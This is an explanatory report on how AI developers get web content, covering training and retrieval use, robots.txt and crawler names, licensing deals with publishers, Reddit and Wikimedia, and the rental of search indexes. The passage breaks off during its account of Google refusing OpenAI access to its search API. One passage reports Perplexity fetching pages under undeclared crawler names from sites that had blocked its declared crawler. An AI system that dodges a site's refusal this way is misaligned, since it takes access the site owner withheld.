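# Paid and privileged access to web content for AI: deals between model developers, search engines and content sites

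## How AI systems obtain web content and where access is rationed

A large language model is a program that writes text, built by training it on an enormous quantity of existing text, much of it from public web pages. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. Their developers need the web to build the models and again whenever a user asks about something too recent for the training text to include. For most of the web's history, any program could fetch almost any public page for free. Site owners increasingly refuse access, charge for it by the page or sell it by private contract. A developer's access to the web therefore depends on what it pays, whom it has a contract with and how much sites depend on the visitors it sends.

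### Training use and retrieval use

*Training use* means using content to build or adjust a model before anyone queries it. The developer gathers pages in bulk and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts their text well. The finished model can answer without going back to the pages, but it has no information from after its cutoff, the date when the training text ends.

*Retrieval use* means fetching content when a user asks a question and basing the answer on it. Developers also call this *grounding*. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for a feature that Anthropic sells to software developers, illustrates which questions need it. Claude searches for recent events, current prices and scores, and facts about people or companies that may have changed. It answers questions about settled facts, mathematics and basic coding without searching.

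This difference in timing affects the price. A developer can pay once for a copy of a publisher's back archive, train on it, and have little reason to buy the same text again, but it has to keep paying for new articles. Search tools already charge by use. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, plus its usual charge for the text the model processes, and Google bills users of its Gemini 3 models for every search query the model runs. These prices are what AI companies charge their own customers and aren't a measure of what publishers earn, but they show that retrieval is a recurring cost that can be counted. Nobody has a comparable count of how often an answer draws on an article from the training text.

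Site owners also treat crawling for training and crawling for search differently. Of the 70 large publishers in FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, 39 fully block OpenAI's training crawler and 16 fully block its search crawler.

Some commentators reject the split between training and retrieval. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank, argues that the two are layers of a single product, because retrieval would be useless without a model that had already learned to write from publishers' text. On this view, paying only for retrieval leaves publishers unpaid for the training text. The argument has some force as a claim about what publishers deserve, but it is less helpful for predicting what they will get, because a developer that already holds the text will probably not pay for it unless a court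 or regulator makes it.

### One question, from prompt to link

If someone asks ChatGPT on the afternoon of a central bank meeting whether interest rates went up, the model has to write a search query before it can answer, because its training text ended months ago. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system typically rewrites the user's question into one or more narrower queries when it relies on outside search providers. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first send a search partner "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after the first results come back, "CHS-114 conference 2025".

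The query goes to a *search index*, which is a search engine's organised copy of the pages it has crawled. A *crawler* is a program that fetches web pages automatically, usually by following links from one page to the next. The index has to be built beforehand because no system can search the live web in the second or two that a user will wait. It also has to be kept up to date. If no crawler has fetched today's announcement from the central bank, the search will return last month's decision.

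Search indexes differ considerably in quality. *The Google antitrust ruling gives its AI rivals one big reason* (Kahn, 2025) attributes Google's lead to crawling more of the web more often and to handling as many as 13 billion searches a day, which help it learn what results people want. Microsoft's Bing has about 4% of the search market, so Microsoft has far fewer queries to learn from, and the gap is widest for unusual queries.

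Software reaches an index through a *search API*, a paid interface that accepts queries and returns results or page text. For each result, Anthropic's search tool returns the address, title, date of the last update and some content. Brave, a browser company with its own search engine, sells a version for AI systems that finds the best pages in Brave's index, splits their text into chunks, ranks the chunks by relevance to the query and returns the top ones. Brave says the whole process takes under 600 milliseconds in 90% of calls.

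If the returned text doesn't have enough detail, the chatbot can fetch the full page. The system then adds the retrieved text to the model's input alongside the user's question, the model writes an answer, and the interface attaches links to the sources. In Anthropic's version, each citation includes up to 150 characters of the source page.

A model can run several searches to answer one question. In an example from Google's documentation, the model ran two queries for "Who won the euro 2024?" and cited Al Jazeera and UEFA, the tournament's organiser. According to Anthropic, a question about a single fact takes one to three searches, and research that compares several things takes ten or more.

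In the central bank example, the user now has the interest rate and a link to the newspaper that reported it, but may well not click the link.

### Crawling in return for visitors

That unclicked link matters because sites originally tolerated crawlers for the visitors they brought. Search engines copied pages into their indexes and showed links to them. The links brought *referral traffic*, meaning visits that a site receives from links in a search engine or an AI answer, and the visitors saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, describes this as an unwritten bargain. No protocol or contract required search engines to send visitors back.

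The number of pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor it refers is a rough measure of what websites get in return for their content. Chowdhury takes the figures from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites and handles more than 20% of the web. In mid-2026 Google requested about five pages per visitor, OpenAI requested in the high hundreds, and Anthropic, after a steep fall, requested just under 2,000. These ratios probably exaggerate the imbalance, because visits from apps often arrive without a marker showing where they came from, crawling for training sends no visitors by design, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the issue, since it sells tools for blocking crawlers. But no plausible correction would bring a ratio in the hundreds down to Google's level.

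### What robots.txt can and cannot do

The standard way for a site to object is a text file from 1994. Martijn Koster devised *robots.txt* when the main worry was crawlers overloading servers, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022. A site owner puts the file at the top level of the site, names a crawler and lists the paths that it may or may not fetch. Two lines are enough to turn away OpenAI's training crawler from an entire site:

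```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Under *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, a crawler that finds no rule for itself in a site's robots.txt file follows the site's general rule. If there is no general rule, or no robots.txt file, the crawler may fetch everything. The standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization." Compliance is voluntary, and the crawler supplies its own name, which robots.txt cannot verify. Chowdhury recounts a case from August 2025 in which Cloudflare documented Perplexity, an AI answer engine, fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had blocked its declared crawler.

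Large developers publish separate bot names for separate jobs. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training text, OAI-SearchBot to build its search results and ChatGPT-User to open a page during a conversation. Anthropic's equivalents are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. A site can therefore refuse the bots that collect training text and still appear in search.

Although the robots have matching names, the two companies' policies differ. Anthropic commits to honouring robots.txt for all three of its robots. OpenAI warns that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts its requests. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed wording that said ChatGPT-User would comply. The same robots.txt file could therefore have given a site different protection before and after that date,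 without the site having any say in the change.

Even when a crawler obeys robots.txt, the file governs only the fetching of a page, and the owner may care more about how the page is used afterwards. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl once and use the copy for both crawlers' purposes. An internet-standards report from the RFC Editor describes the general problem as "crawl time vs. inference time". The owner states a preference when the crawler visits, but the use they object to may happen much later, when a model is answering questions.

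On 30 October 2026 several developers agreed to support a shared robots.txt signal that means "no AI training", so that site owners need not keep a separate rule for every company. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI commits to the signal as a "voluntary effort" and plans to implement it in the coming months. Anthropic has begun to recognise it, although a rule that names ClaudeBot still takes priority. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google and Microsoft also back the signal, and that at Google it will also cover grounding for Gemini. The signal has no field for a price, so owners who would allow training for payment still have to state that elsewhere.

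A site owner who wants to enforce a refusal needs a login, a paywall or a network that blocks the crawler before it reaches the page. Cloudflare blocks crawlers for many sites, and its defaults matter because few owners change them. For domains that join from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare by default blocks training crawlers and AI agents on pages that carry advertising.

### Four routes to the same page

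If a site refuses a developer's crawler, the developer may still get its pages another way. These routes differ in who can refuse access, who is paid, and how much text the developer receives.

| Route | Who can refuse | Who can charge | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own crawler | The site, by request or by blocking | The site, if it can block crawlers that do not pay | Full text of open pages |
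| A rented search index | The index's owner; a site only by shutting out that search engine | The index's owner | Links and snippets, or extracted page text |
| A direct feed | The content owner | The content owner | Whatever the contract covers, which can include paywalled text and a live feed |
| A third party's scraped copy | Nobody in advance; the search engine can block or sue | The scraping company | Links and snippets copied from another company's results |

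A developer that crawls the web itself doesn't depend on a supplier, but a good index takes years to build. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified at Google's antitrust trial that OpenAI hoped to serve about 80% of its search traffic from its own index but was "nowhere near close", Kahn reports.

Renting access to a search index is quicker than building one, if an owner is willing to rent. Microsoft sells access to Bing's index, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as a search engine that may receive queries from business and university accounts. Google had partnerships with Apple and Meta but turned OpenAI down in 2024. Brave says its index is one of only three independent indexes of global scale in the West. It has an interest in saying so, but if the count is roughly right, a developer refused by one owner has few others to ask.

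With a direct feed, the content owner is the seller. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* lists "content provided directly by our partners" as a source, along with outside search providers. Meta has an arrangement of this kind with the news agency Reuters for questions about current affairs.

When the owner of a search index refuses to sell access, AI developers can buy scraped results instead. SerpApi, a company in Austin, runs Google searches, copies the results and sells them, and Kahn found that it had once listed OpenAI as a customer. Peec AI, which sells analytics on AI search, concluded in its September 2026 investigation *ChatGPT search result providers* that ChatGPT combines its own index with at least eight outside suppliers. Some of them scrape Google, including one that supplies news results. Peec AI inferred part of the list from traces in the data that ChatGPT's servers send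 to the browser. If the list is correct, OpenAI gets a version of the results Google declined to sell it, on terms set by neither Google nor the sites in those results. Google has sued SerpApi, however, so this supply may not last.

### The ladder of access tiers

*Tiered access* is an arrangement in which different AI developers get different amounts, quality or speed of web content, depending on payment, contract or market position. From the bottom, the tiers run as follows:

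1. **Open crawling.** The developer takes what sites leave open, as GPTBot does on a site whose robots.txt has no rule against it.
2. **Pay-per-crawl.** The crawler pays a set price for each page it fetches. Cloudflare has run such a scheme as a private trial since July 2025.
3. **A rented index.** The developer pays per query for someone else's crawling. Brave charges $5 per 1,000 requests.
4. **A bilateral deal.** One developer and one content owner negotiate a contract, as Meta and Reuters did.
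5. **Access through market position.** Google's crawler serves both its search engine and its AI products, and Google supplies roughly 88% of referral traffic by the figures Chowdhury cites. Few sites can afford to turn it away. Cloudflare estimates that Google sees about twice as much of the web as leading AI companies do.

The order is approximate. A rented index covers far more sites than any single contract, but a contract may provide complete articles from behind a paywall. Large developers have several kinds of access at once. Google's position is also under some pressure. Cloudflare's *Say it once* sets conditions for crawlers that combine search with training. To avoid being blocked on sites that refuse training, their operators must honour a "no training" preference, let sites opt out of AI summaries and show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's search results.

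Brookings finds that bilateral deals go mostly to publishers with national or global brands, which are the most able to sue. A growing number of intermediaries offer smaller sites blocking tools and marketplaces. Local newspapers and publishers in languages other than English are largely absent from the market.

The terms each side will accept depend on its *outside option*, which is what it gets without a deal. A developer might use a scraped copy or a rival newspaper's account of the same event. A publisher can block the developer's crawler and hope that readers come directly to its site.

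Different questions about paid access to web content call for different evidence. Contracts and company accounts show what some developers paid and what they received, but only where a party disclosed the terms. Court records reveal refusals and price lists that companies would have kept private, and rulings help establish what a developer may take without paying. Market trials can test whether crawler operators will pay a posted price. They include trials of the *collective licence*, one licence that covers many owners and divides the fees among them. Researchers use economic models to work out who gains from a deal under stated assumptions, which may not hold. Surveys of robots.txt files can count the sites that object to crawling and the crawlers they name, but they don't show whether those crawlers obeyed. Traffic data show how a site's visits changed after it blocked crawlers or signed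 a deal, though usually much else was changing too. To learn whether closed sites and paid deals make chatbots' answers better or worse, researchers have to query the chatbots in experiments and audits.

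## Contracts and company accounts: deals between AI developers and content sites

AI developers have signed contracts with newspapers, magazines, discussion sites and reference works since 2022, but almost nobody outside the companies has seen one. The public learns about them from company filings, announcements and people who talk to journalists. A *disclosed* figure is one that a party to the deal has published, while a *reported* figure comes from the press, often from unnamed sources. Filings deserve more trust because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, but most of the well-known prices are reported. The main exception is the discussion site Reddit, which had to describe its licences in a filing, covered by 404 Media, when it prepared to sell shares to the public in February 2024.

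### What developers pay

News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, has the largest known deal between a news publisher and an AI developer. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay it a reported $250 million or more over five years. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) collected the terms of 24 AI data deals in *The Economics of AI Training Data*. They note that News Corp receives part of this sum as credits for OpenAI's software. The companies have not disclosed how much of the $250 million is cash.

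In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta would pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). The Journal was well placed to know, since News Corp owns it. But $50 million is a maximum, and Meta's partners have disclosed little about how their deals work, so the actual payments could be well below that.

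Spread evenly, the OpenAI deal brings News Corp about $12.5 million a quarter. In its latest quarter, the company had revenue of $2.28 billion and net income of $215 million, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). The fee is worth just over 0.5% of revenue but nearly 6% of net income, though the second figure slightly overstates the deal's contribution because the fee is counted before tax and net income after it. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, a former content-licensing executive who keeps a log of 99 AI licensing deals, calls this kind of money "gravy". The description is fair, because the newsroom has already paid for the articles and almost all of the fee is profit. Kelly thinks the OpenAI money could exceed what most of News Corp's publications earn.

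The New York Times has made deals with two AI developers while suing a third. Kelly's log begins with a $100 million arrangement between the Times and Google. Kelly believes the Times sued OpenAI so quickly, at the end of 2023, because this arrangement had already shown it what its content was worth. In May 2025 the Times licensed its content to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. That is $5 million to $6 million a quarter, roughly enough to cover the $4 million in AI litigation costs in the Times's latest results.

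Prices are much lower outside the biggest English-language groups. OpenAI recently signed deals with India's two largest newspaper groups. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) cites a report by the trade publication E4m that the deal with Bennett, Coleman and Co, publisher of the Times of India, could be worth about $5 million a year and the one with the Indian Express Group $3 million. If those figures are right, News Corp gets about ten times as much from OpenAI as Bennett, Coleman and Co does.

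Many deals have no publicly known price. Condé Nast's contract with Meta became public on 30 November 2026 only because its departing chief executive, Roger Lynch, had mentioned it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people and two people familiar with the matter told Davies.

| Deal | Value | Status of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits | Reported | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
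| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Reported | Davies |
| New York Times and Google | $100 million | Reported | The Media Copilot |
| New York Times and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Reported | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| Reddit's licences of January 2024 | At least $203 million over two to three years | Disclosed | 404 Media |
| Reddit and Google | $60 million a year | Reported | 404 Media |
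| Bennett, Coleman and OpenAI | About $5 million a year | Reported | Tobitt |
| Indian Express and OpenAI | About $3 million a year | Reported | Tobitt |
| Associated Press and Anthropic | Secret | None | Ehsan |
| Condé Nast and Meta | Secret | None | Davies |

Readers can check some of these numbers roughly against company accounts, but companies rarely report AI licensing revenue separately. People Inc., the largest magazine publisher in the US, reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. Apple News is a news app, so part of that revenue is unrelated to AI, and the accounts don't show how much.

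### What a contract covers

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that earns most of its revenue from licensing, has sold its work to AI developers in four ways. In 2023 it licensed its archive to OpenAI. In January 2025 it agreed to supply a real-time feed to Google's Gemini chatbot, and later that year it joined a marketplace where Microsoft pays for each use. Adweek, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the AP sold polling data to Anthropic just before the US midterm elections in November 2026. On election night, Claude's answers about the polls credited the AP. According to Ehsan, Adweek didn't report whether Anthropic also gets the AP's race calls, election results or archive.

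The archive is mainly useful for training and the live feed for retrieval. The French news agency AFP also sells a live feed to the AI company Mistral, whose chatbot can access about 2,300 new stories a day in six languages, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*.

Contracts also specify what the developer may do with the text. Amazon may train its models on New York Times content and may also use summaries and short excerpts in products such as its Alexa speakers. The Washington Post's 2025 announcement with OpenAI covers summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT's answers and doesn't mention training. The contract may still allow training, because the announcement is publicity that both companies approved, and either may have had reasons to leave the subject out.

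The fee can be fixed or depend on use. Neil Vogel, the chief executive of People Inc., calls his company's OpenAI deal "all you can eat" and Microsoft's marketplace "a la carte". With a fixed fee, the publisher gets paid even if no user ever asks about its articles, and the developer can use them as often as it likes at no extra cost. Pay-per-use earns the publisher more if its articles are popular, but it risks earning nothing if nobody asks about them. Some contracts combine the two. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the OpenAI deal of Dotdash Meredith, as People Inc. was then called, as at least $16 million a year plus a variable part, so Vogel's phrase seems to describe only the fixed part.

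Oderinwale and Kazlauskas classify most licences as non-exclusive and the News Corp–OpenAI deal as exclusive, and argue that exclusivity earns a higher price. But News Corp has since licensed its content to Meta, so the exclusivity must either have applied to only some AI developers or have ended early. A single large deal also can't show that exclusivity raises the price, since News Corp would probably have received a high fee without it.

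Publishers usually get attribution as well as money. Axios's three-year deal with OpenAI provides for credit and links to its site in ChatGPT's answers, and The Guardian's provides for attribution of summaries and extracts. A link at the end of an answer may count as attribution but bring very few readers. Other contracts tie the content to a particular product. Condé Nast and Hearst licensed their magazines to Amazon for Rufus, its shopping assistant, and Google's pilot programme with newspapers puts AI-written article overviews on the papers' own Google News pages. None of the 2025 deals that Digiday lists comes with a public promise that a publisher will appear in a certain share of answers or above its competitors.

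Publishers often receive part of their payment in forms other than money. The Guardian gets to build products with OpenAI's technology. Axios used OpenAI funding to open local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas warn that software credits create lock-in, because once a publisher has built its systems around OpenAI's tools, changing supplier becomes expensive and the publisher enters its next negotiation in a weaker position. The warning is reasonable, but it describes an incentive, and they don't document a publisher that was locked in.

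Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, has a deal with OpenAI that puts a request-a-quote button in ChatGPT's answers. A user who asks for a plumber can send an enquiry through Yelp without visiting its site. Kelly calls this licensing content to commerce and expects the Times eventually to sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside answers in the same way. The arrangement suits Yelp because it makes money when someone hires a plumber. A newspaper that depends on income from advertisements beside its articles has nothing comparable to sell through a button, unless it can sell subscriptions there.

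### The shift from training to retrieval

By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, about 40% to 50% of deals emphasized training, and retrieval was catching up.

These two figures measure slightly different things. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so some of the deals Kelly now classes as mainly about retrieval may still grant training rights. If he had asked in both years whether a deal *included* training, the fall would probably look smaller. Digiday's review of 2025 supports this, describing the typical agreement as one that lets a developer train on the publisher's content, often including paywalled articles. In December 2025, Meta signed seven publishers, including CNN, Fox News and USA Today, to bring their content into its Llama models.

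The direction of the change still seems right, because the newer contracts contain terms that make sense only for retrieval. Training a model doesn't require election-night polling data, because election night is over long before the next model comes out. Request-a-quote buttons and per-use payments also make sense only for live answers.

Kelly thinks there is still a market for training text. He rejects the claim that developers have run out of material, pointing out that people record more of the world every year. Some sites have also built their business around training. *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* reports that Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, has moved from advertising to packaging its data for AI training. But its users asked about 50,000 questions a month in late 2025, down from 200,000 in 2014, because many now ask a chatbot instead. It can keep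 selling its archive, but it has less and less new material to add.

### Reddit's licences and its closure to search engines

Reddit is the best-documented seller and an example of how a site can use access as a bargaining tool. Its users write posts and comments for free, and Reddit supplies them in bulk through its Data API, an interface that lets other companies' software collect them without crawling the site.

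Reddit took a hard line on access before it had any big licences. In 2023 it raised the price of its Data API so much that the developers of its most popular third-party apps shut them down, and it did not give way to the largest user protest in its history. That October, The Washington Post reported that Reddit had threatened to block Google's and Bing's search crawlers unless AI companies paid for training data. A source told the Post that Reddit "can survive without search", according to a later Verge article.

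In January 2024 Reddit signed data licences worth a disclosed total of $203.0 million, with terms of two to three years. According to mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, which summarises the listing documents, the buyers get continuous access to the Data API and quarterly data transfers. Google announced its licence on 22 February, the day Reddit filed to go public. Reuters had reported the price as $60 million a year. Over three years that would be $180 million, which is most of the disclosed total if Google's licence was one of those signed in January.

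OpenAI followed with its own Reddit deal in May 2024, and neither side has disclosed the price. OpenAI uses Reddit's Data API to bring Reddit posts into ChatGPT. In return, Reddit builds features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI became a Reddit advertising partner. Because money and services move in both directions, even a disclosed licence fee wouldn't show what each side gains overall.

In July 2024 Reddit carried out a version of its earlier threat by changing its robots.txt file to disallow crawlers in general. New Reddit posts stopped appearing in Bing and several smaller search engines, but Google, which had a contract with Reddit, kept showing them. Reddit told journalists that the change was unrelated to the Google deal. It said it had been in talks with several search engines, some of which couldn't or wouldn't make enforceable promises about their use of its content, including for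 AI.

That explanation may well be sincere, since a contract can control what happens to a page after a crawler has fetched it and robots.txt can't. But Google, which had made enforceable promises, was also paying Reddit a reported $60 million a year, and outsiders can't tell whether Reddit cared more about the promises or the money. Reddit also lost few visitors by shutting out the other search engines, because they had sent it little traffic. Google, which kept its access, supplied about half of Reddit's traffic in late 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit*.

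The closure changed what a licence was worth. When Google announced its deal, it said the deal did not affect its use of Reddit pages that any crawler could fetch. By October 2024, Fortune (2024) was crediting the Google and OpenAI agreements with allowing Reddit results to appear in Google's search engine and in ChatGPT. Both descriptions could have been accurate at the time, because in February a buyer paid for faster and tidier delivery of pages that were already open, and after July it also paid for permission that its rivals lacked.

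Reddit's accounts show that licensing has grown without becoming a bigger part of the business. In the first half of 2024, Reddit expected more than $66 million from licensing that year, about 6% of its projected revenue, according to an opinion piece by the investor Tomasz Tunguz in The Information. In the third quarter of 2026, "other revenue", which includes licensing, came to $48 million (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). That was 35% more than a year earlier and up from $43 million in the previous quarter, but only 5.4% of total revenue, because advertising grew faster.

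Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year, or $15 million a quarter, which is less than 2% of Reddit's quarterly revenue. Advertising, which depends on visitors, brought in $847 million in the same quarter. Google therefore matters much more to Reddit as a source of readers than as a customer for data, and in 2026 that readership began to decline. Search referrals fell by more than one million a week on average in October, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, suspects that Google's AI summaries and its AI Mode, which answers questions in a chat, are contributing to the decline, but he has not put a number on their effect.

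Huffman has become less hopeful about these partnerships. By August 2026, The Wall Street Journal was reporting that Reddit might end its Google licence, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* (2026), and Huffman was telling investors that Reddit was "still looking for that win-win". A year earlier, he had said that AI search was not yet bringing traffic, but he called relations with Reddit's AI partners "healthy" and hoped the companies could improve each other's products, AdExchanger reported.

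The timing of that report makes sense, because licences signed in January 2024 for two to three years run out by January 2027 unless renewed. In its accounts for 2025, Reddit reported $143.7 million in revenue still to come from contracts longer than a year, mainly from content licensing. That is roughly a year's worth of "other revenue" at the late-2025 rate, so Reddit will soon have to renegotiate the contracts behind much of this income or lose it.

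Reddit is also preparing a stronger barrier than robots.txt. It plans to test a version of the site that only logged-in users can read, in one or more countries outside the US, in the last quarter of 2026. The company says this could improve recommendations and advertising and give it more control over its data. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) lists keeping AI companies from scraping as one of the aims. The test is less risky for Reddit than it would be for most sites, because logged-in users and app users bring in more than 80% of what it earns from its audience. Reddit still warns investors that it could lose users and advertising reach.

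### Wikimedia Enterprise and the price of delivery

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sells access to the site's articles through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, although their Creative Commons licence already lets anyone reuse them for free, including for profit. Google signed up in 2022, and in January 2026 the foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity were also customers. The fees are secret.

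These companies are paying for delivery of the data. A free account with the service gets limited updates. Paying customers get a daily copy of the data, a live stream of every edit, a higher limit on requests (how high depends on the fee) and technical support from people. Editors change Wikipedia constantly, so a developer that relied on crawling would have to fetch millions of pages repeatedly to find the changes.

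The foundation wanted this partly because crawlers send Wikipedia more requests than human readers do. Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, said that crawlers gathering training data had sharply raised its server and memory costs. The foundation has asked developers to support it financially, use the paid service instead of crawling, and credit Wikipedia in their answers. It can't refuse them the text, so its bargaining power comes from offering a better way to get it and, presumably, from the embarrassment to rich companies of raising a charity's costs.

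Wikimedia Enterprise is a useful comparison for the news deals, which some commentators suspect developers sign mainly to avoid lawsuits. Wikimedia's licence already permits developers to use its content, so those who pay must place some value on fast, clean data itself. It is impossible to say how much without knowing the fees.

### Why each side signs

Publishers mostly say they want payment, and most are flexible about its form. Vogel has said People Inc. is happy with either a flat fee or pay-per-use if its content is "respected and paid for". Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, describes AI companies as choosing between "compensation" and "confiscation". Kristin Heitmann, the AP's chief revenue officer, gave a less financial reason for joining Microsoft's marketplace. She called the marketplace early and experimental, but said the AP wanted to be involved so that it could object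 when necessary, on behalf of its customers as well as itself.

The developers say less about what they need, which is easier to infer from their products. Meta launched an AI assistant called Muse in the US in autumn 2026 and is now expanding it abroad, where users ask about local news, sports and politics. Meta's publisher deals include News Corp's British titles and Le Monde in France. David Buttle, a publishing consultant, told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could also support the shopping features Meta is building.

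Legal risk plays a part in some deals. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a deal with the company. Kelly predicts that OpenAI will settle with The New York Times before it sells shares to the public, reasoning that investors dislike open lawsuits. According to media executives, Anthropic believed as of August 2026 that its use of publishers' content was covered by fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and had no plans to buy licences. About three months later, with its own share sale approaching, it signed a contract with the AP for polling data. Ehsan sees this as a change of policy, but one such contract is weak evidence, because Anthropic could believe that it may train on old articles without paying and still need a supplier for numbers that are only minutes old.

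The motives for these deals are hard to separate because one contract can serve all of them. A developer that pays News Corp gets a supply of articles and is much less likely to be sued by it, and a single fee covers both. Economists treat the fee as the result of a bargain that depends on how well each side would do without a deal, but the contracts that would show how the parties valued each part are secret.

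### Who gets a deal

A map by the Center for Journalism and Liberty, part of a US think tank that campaigns against monopolies, divides the market into three tiers: well-known publishers with contracts, others that use intermediaries, and a large remainder with neither. The map counts more than a dozen intermediaries, such as TollBit, ScalePost and ProRata, and its bottom tier includes local newspapers, regional broadcasters, and ethnic and indigenous media. A co-author of the map, writing for Brookings, argues that publishers in the first tier are "negotiating blind" because developers don't tell them how often a model uses their work or how much money it makes.

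The same commentary describes a double bind for publishers. AI products reduce traffic to their sites, which pushes them towards licensing, but companies that make those products, such as Microsoft, increasingly run the licensing marketplaces. Smaller intermediaries may not remain an alternative for long, since most depend on venture capital and a large technology company could buy them.

Some publishers in other languages do have deals, which qualifies the map's claim that they are largely absent. OpenAI has signed Schibsted in Norway and Folha in Brazil, Meta has signed Le Monde, and Google's pilot includes Der Spiegel in Germany, El País in Spain and Kompas in Indonesia. All are among the leading news publishers in their countries. A publisher's standing in its own market seems to be what matters, and a small newspaper is about as badly placed in Ohio as in Norway.

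Local titles are included in AI deals when they belong to a large group. USA Today Co. included more than 200 local publications in its deal with Perplexity. Independent owners have more often gone to court. In one recent case, more than 30 US local newspaper companies with about 400 titles between them sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

Kelly divides the market differently and thinks medium-sized publishers fare worst. Big publishers have lawyers, and small ones mostly want people to discover them, so they may welcome an unpaid mention in a chatbot. A medium-sized publisher has too much to lose from free use but lacks the bargaining power to negotiate. This account fits the signed deals about as well as the three-tier map does. The two differ on how much the smallest sites are losing, which can't be determined from a list of contracts because those sites have none.

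Lists of deals include only those that were signed and became public. They leave out failed negotiations and publishers that asked for a price and never got an answer. Signed deals can also stay hidden. Amazon and Meta were already paying Wikimedia before anyone announced it, and the AP and Condé Nast deals became public through leaks. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call their collection incomplete but representative. Nobody can check whether it is representative, because most transactions are private. Journalists also have more reason to report a $250 million contract than a $50,000 one, so the typical price is probably well below the typical published price.

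Publishers that sign a deal may not earn much either. ProRata, which runs an AI search engine, promised publishers half of its revenue and had signed more than 500 of them by June 2025. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata had not yet paid any of them.

Companies that are paid for their text usually don't share the money with the people who wrote it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 deals and count 17 as paying nothing to the original creators, such as News Corp's journalists and Reddit's users. The count is rough because it covers music, medical records and two corporate acquisitions as well as web content, and because the 17 include deals whose payments to creators the table marks as unclear or partial. Le Monde is the only exception among the news publishers in the collection. Its journalists receive 25% of its AI licensing revenue because their unions bargained for it.

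## Court records and price lists: renting a search engine's index

A contract with News Corp gives an AI developer only News Corp's articles, but chatbot users also ask about train times, local court rulings and how to fix a particular dishwasher. No developer can negotiate with every site that might have the answer, so developers need an index of the whole web. Those without one can rent a search engine's. Outsiders know about these rentals mainly from price lists, the US government's antitrust case against Google, and copyright lawsuits between Brave and several newspaper companies.

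### Why so few companies have an index

Brave spent more than ten years building its search engine and still has less than 1% of the market, according to its complaint against News Corp (Brave, 2025). Other apparent alternatives to Google, such as DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, show results from Microsoft's Bing.

Crawling billions of pages is expensive, and a new search engine also has few users. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) found that Google uses data about its users at every stage of search, from choosing what to crawl to ranking the results. For example, if most people who type a certain phrase skip the top result and click the third, Google can move the third one up. A search engine with few users can't learn much this way, so its results stay worse and it stays small.

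Google widened this gap by paying phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it the default search engine. Roughly half of all US searches go through the defaults these contracts covered. In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally used the contracts to maintain a monopoly.

Unlike most would-be competitors, the big AI developers already have users. Google estimated that ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025. Those queries give OpenAI plenty to learn from, although a user who reads an answer without clicking a link reveals less about which pages were good. Even so, OpenAI told the court that its own index was still far short of its goal.

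A developer that rents can start the same day and pays only for the searches it runs.

A developer that rents a search index depends on a supplier that may also be a rival. Google and Microsoft both have their own chatbots, and Brave's complaint cites a March 2023 news report that Microsoft had ordered competing chatbot makers to stop using Bing's data. The developer also misses any pages that the supplier's index lacks. For example, after Reddit blocked search engines that had no contract with it, a developer renting from one of those search engines would have missed new Reddit posts.

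### Who got Google's results

In July 2024, OpenAI asked Google for access to its search API, writing that it would help OpenAI give users a better product. Google refused in August, saying the arrangement would involve too many competitors. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT later testified that the company had had serious quality problems with another supplier.

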